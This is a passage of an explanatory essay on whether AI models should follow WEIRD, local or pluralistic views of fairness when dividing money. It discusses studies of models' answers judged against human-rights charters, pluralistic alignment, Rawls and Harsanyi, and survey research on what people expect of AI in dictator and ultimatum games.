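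In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether models with less WEIRD values are more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. They put questions from this survey to five models and measured how closely the answers matched those of people in different countries. GPT-3.5 was closest to WEIRD values overall, and BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, was furthest from them. Three AI judges then compared each answer with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. The table shows the percentage of answers that at least two judges labelled as violations.

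| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues write that less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. This seems to refer to the gap between those two models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, which is 2.1 percentage points for Qwen and 3.7 for BLOOM. The gaps with GPT-3.5 are only 0.1 and 1.7 points. BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters, although the difference under the African charter was tiny. GPT-4 did best throughout, but that could be because it was more capable or had more safety training.

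The judging was also too rough to support conclusions about such small gaps. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM served as the judges, so they were partly grading their own answers. When the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, the AI verdicts were right about 91 percent of the time. Some of the supposed violations were factual claims rather than moral opinions. For example, the judges counted it as a violation when a model answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running for office, which is true in some countries.

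So the experiment is weak evidence that making models less WEIRD makes them worse on human rights. But the objection to following local opinion doesn't depend on the experiment, because the survey answers about wife-beating already show that matching a population's opinions can mean endorsing serious wrongs.

Critics may reply that human rights are themselves a WEIRD standard. Neuman warns that a model whose answers always invoke rights and inclusion may be repeating the professional norms of particular institutions, and that calling those answers unbiased would treat one historical morality as neutral. The regional charters partly answer this objection because they all endorse dignity and equality, though they differ in emphasis (the African charter, for instance, gives more weight to collective rights).

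These standards still don't settle most questions about dividing money. They can rule out paying a woman less than a man for the same work, but they don't determine whether a lottery winner should share the prize. Neuman suggests testing models on invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, to see whether familiar group names affect a judgment that should depend only on people's circumstances. A model with an egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian view could pass this test, as long as it applied that view consistently.

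A similar problem arises when philosophers try to derive fair rules from impartiality. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Suppose two people can either get $40 each, or get $80 for one and $20 for the other. Someone equally likely to be either person would expect $40 from the first option and $50 from the second. Harsanyi's reasoning therefore favours the second option, provided each dollar is worth the same to whoever gets it, while Rawls's favours the first because the worse-off person gets $40 instead of $20.

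### Should an AI offer more than one answer?

If reasonable people disagree about fairness, an AI might do better to reflect their disagreement than to take a side. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call this goal pluralistic alignment and describe three ways a model could pursue it. The model could present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or give each answer about as often as a given population does.

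Suppose a manager asks how to divide a bonus between two employees, one of whom sold more because she happened to get richer clients. A model that presents the range of views could explain why some people would split the bonus equally and others would reward sales. This approach addresses Neuman's worry that a single moderate answer can hide groups of people with incompatible values. But the developer has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and agreement can't settle that either, because if popularity were sufficient, the model would have to include the view that a husband may beat his wife.

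A division affects at least two people, and often only one of them is talking to the AI, so adapting to the user may be less respectful than it seems. For example, a brother and sister may be dividing an inheritance. The sister cared for their parents and thinks care should count, while the brother favours equal shares. If each consults a chatbot that adopts the user's view, both will come away with better arguments for what they already wanted. A chatbot that guesses a user's view from their country or language may also guess wrong, because models often misjudge what people in other countries value.

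Matching the proportions of opinion in a population makes sense when an AI is predicting people's judgments, but it would be strange when the AI is giving advice. If 60 percent of people favour equal bonuses, the AI would tell 60 of every 100 managers that equal shares are fair and tell the other 40 something else, even if their employees were in the same situation.

Neuman thinks a model should represent different positions accurately, identify their consequences and protect people from abuse by majorities. Its reasons should also hold up when someone rewords the question. He adds that simulating a community's views is no substitute for consulting its members. A model might help a logging company anticipate what Tsimane villagers will say about sharing timber proceeds, but the company would still have to ask them.

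### What people expect of an AI that divides money

People may hold an AI to different standards from a person. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Some read that a person had made the decision, and others that the person had delegated it to a language model. The researchers paid raters by Krupka and Weber's method and converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

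An equal split received the highest average rating in both cases. But people rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the model made them, including the equal split and every split that gave the recipient less than half. The largest gap, for giving £4, was a modest 0.21 points on a scale where neighbouring answers were 0.67 points apart. Ratings did not clearly differ for gifts of £8 or more.

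Another 1,505 people, in the United States, rated how appropriate it would be to refuse various offers in an ultimatum game. They considered it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person the model represents. Two of the small models that Araujo and Uhlig tested offered more than 60 percent on average, the kind of generosity these raters seem to dislike. Ratings did not clearly differ for low offers, or when a model refused on someone's behalf.

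Human behaviour in the games may therefore be the wrong target for an AI agent. Students often give nothing in the dictator game, and people consider this even less appropriate when an AI does it. People also give less partly because they want to keep the money, which a model has no use for. In a 2016 article for Evonomics, Henrich argues that people who make low offers in small-scale societies are favouring their families and local networks over strangers. A model has no family to favour. It may have good reason to protect a villager's family when it is bargaining for that villager, but not when it is dividing money between two other people.

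People still rated an equal split highest, so the ratings don't show that they want a completely different rule for AI. They rated even that split lower when a model chose it, so some of them may have disliked the idea of delegating the decision. Ratings can also differ from behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people were less likely to refuse generous offers from an AI than from a person, although that game had several rounds. All the raters lived in Western countries, and nobody seems to have asked the Machiguenga or the Tsimane what an AI should do with other people's money.

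### What people everywhere do agree on

The clearest agreement across the societies in the field data is that none played as if everyone cared only about money. Henrich writes in Evonomics that chimpanzees, by contrast, come close to pure self-interest: they do not refuse offers in the ultimatum game or pay to punish in the third-party game, and they show no measurable concern for whether others get an equal share.

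This finding is about societies, and some individuals in them gave nothing. It is also about behaviour, so it can't prove that people everywhere consider selfishness unfair. Still, it would be surprising if so many people gave money to strangers who couldn't refuse it and none of them thought there was any reason to share.

Suppose people everywhere think a person who receives $100 should share some of it with an anonymous partner. An AI that recommended giving $1 would have little support in any of the societies studied. But average ultimatum game offers in those societies ranged from about 25 to 58 percent, so recommendations of $25, $40 and $50 would each be close to the average somewhere. To choose among them, the AI would need some other reason, such as what the partner needs or how the money was earned.
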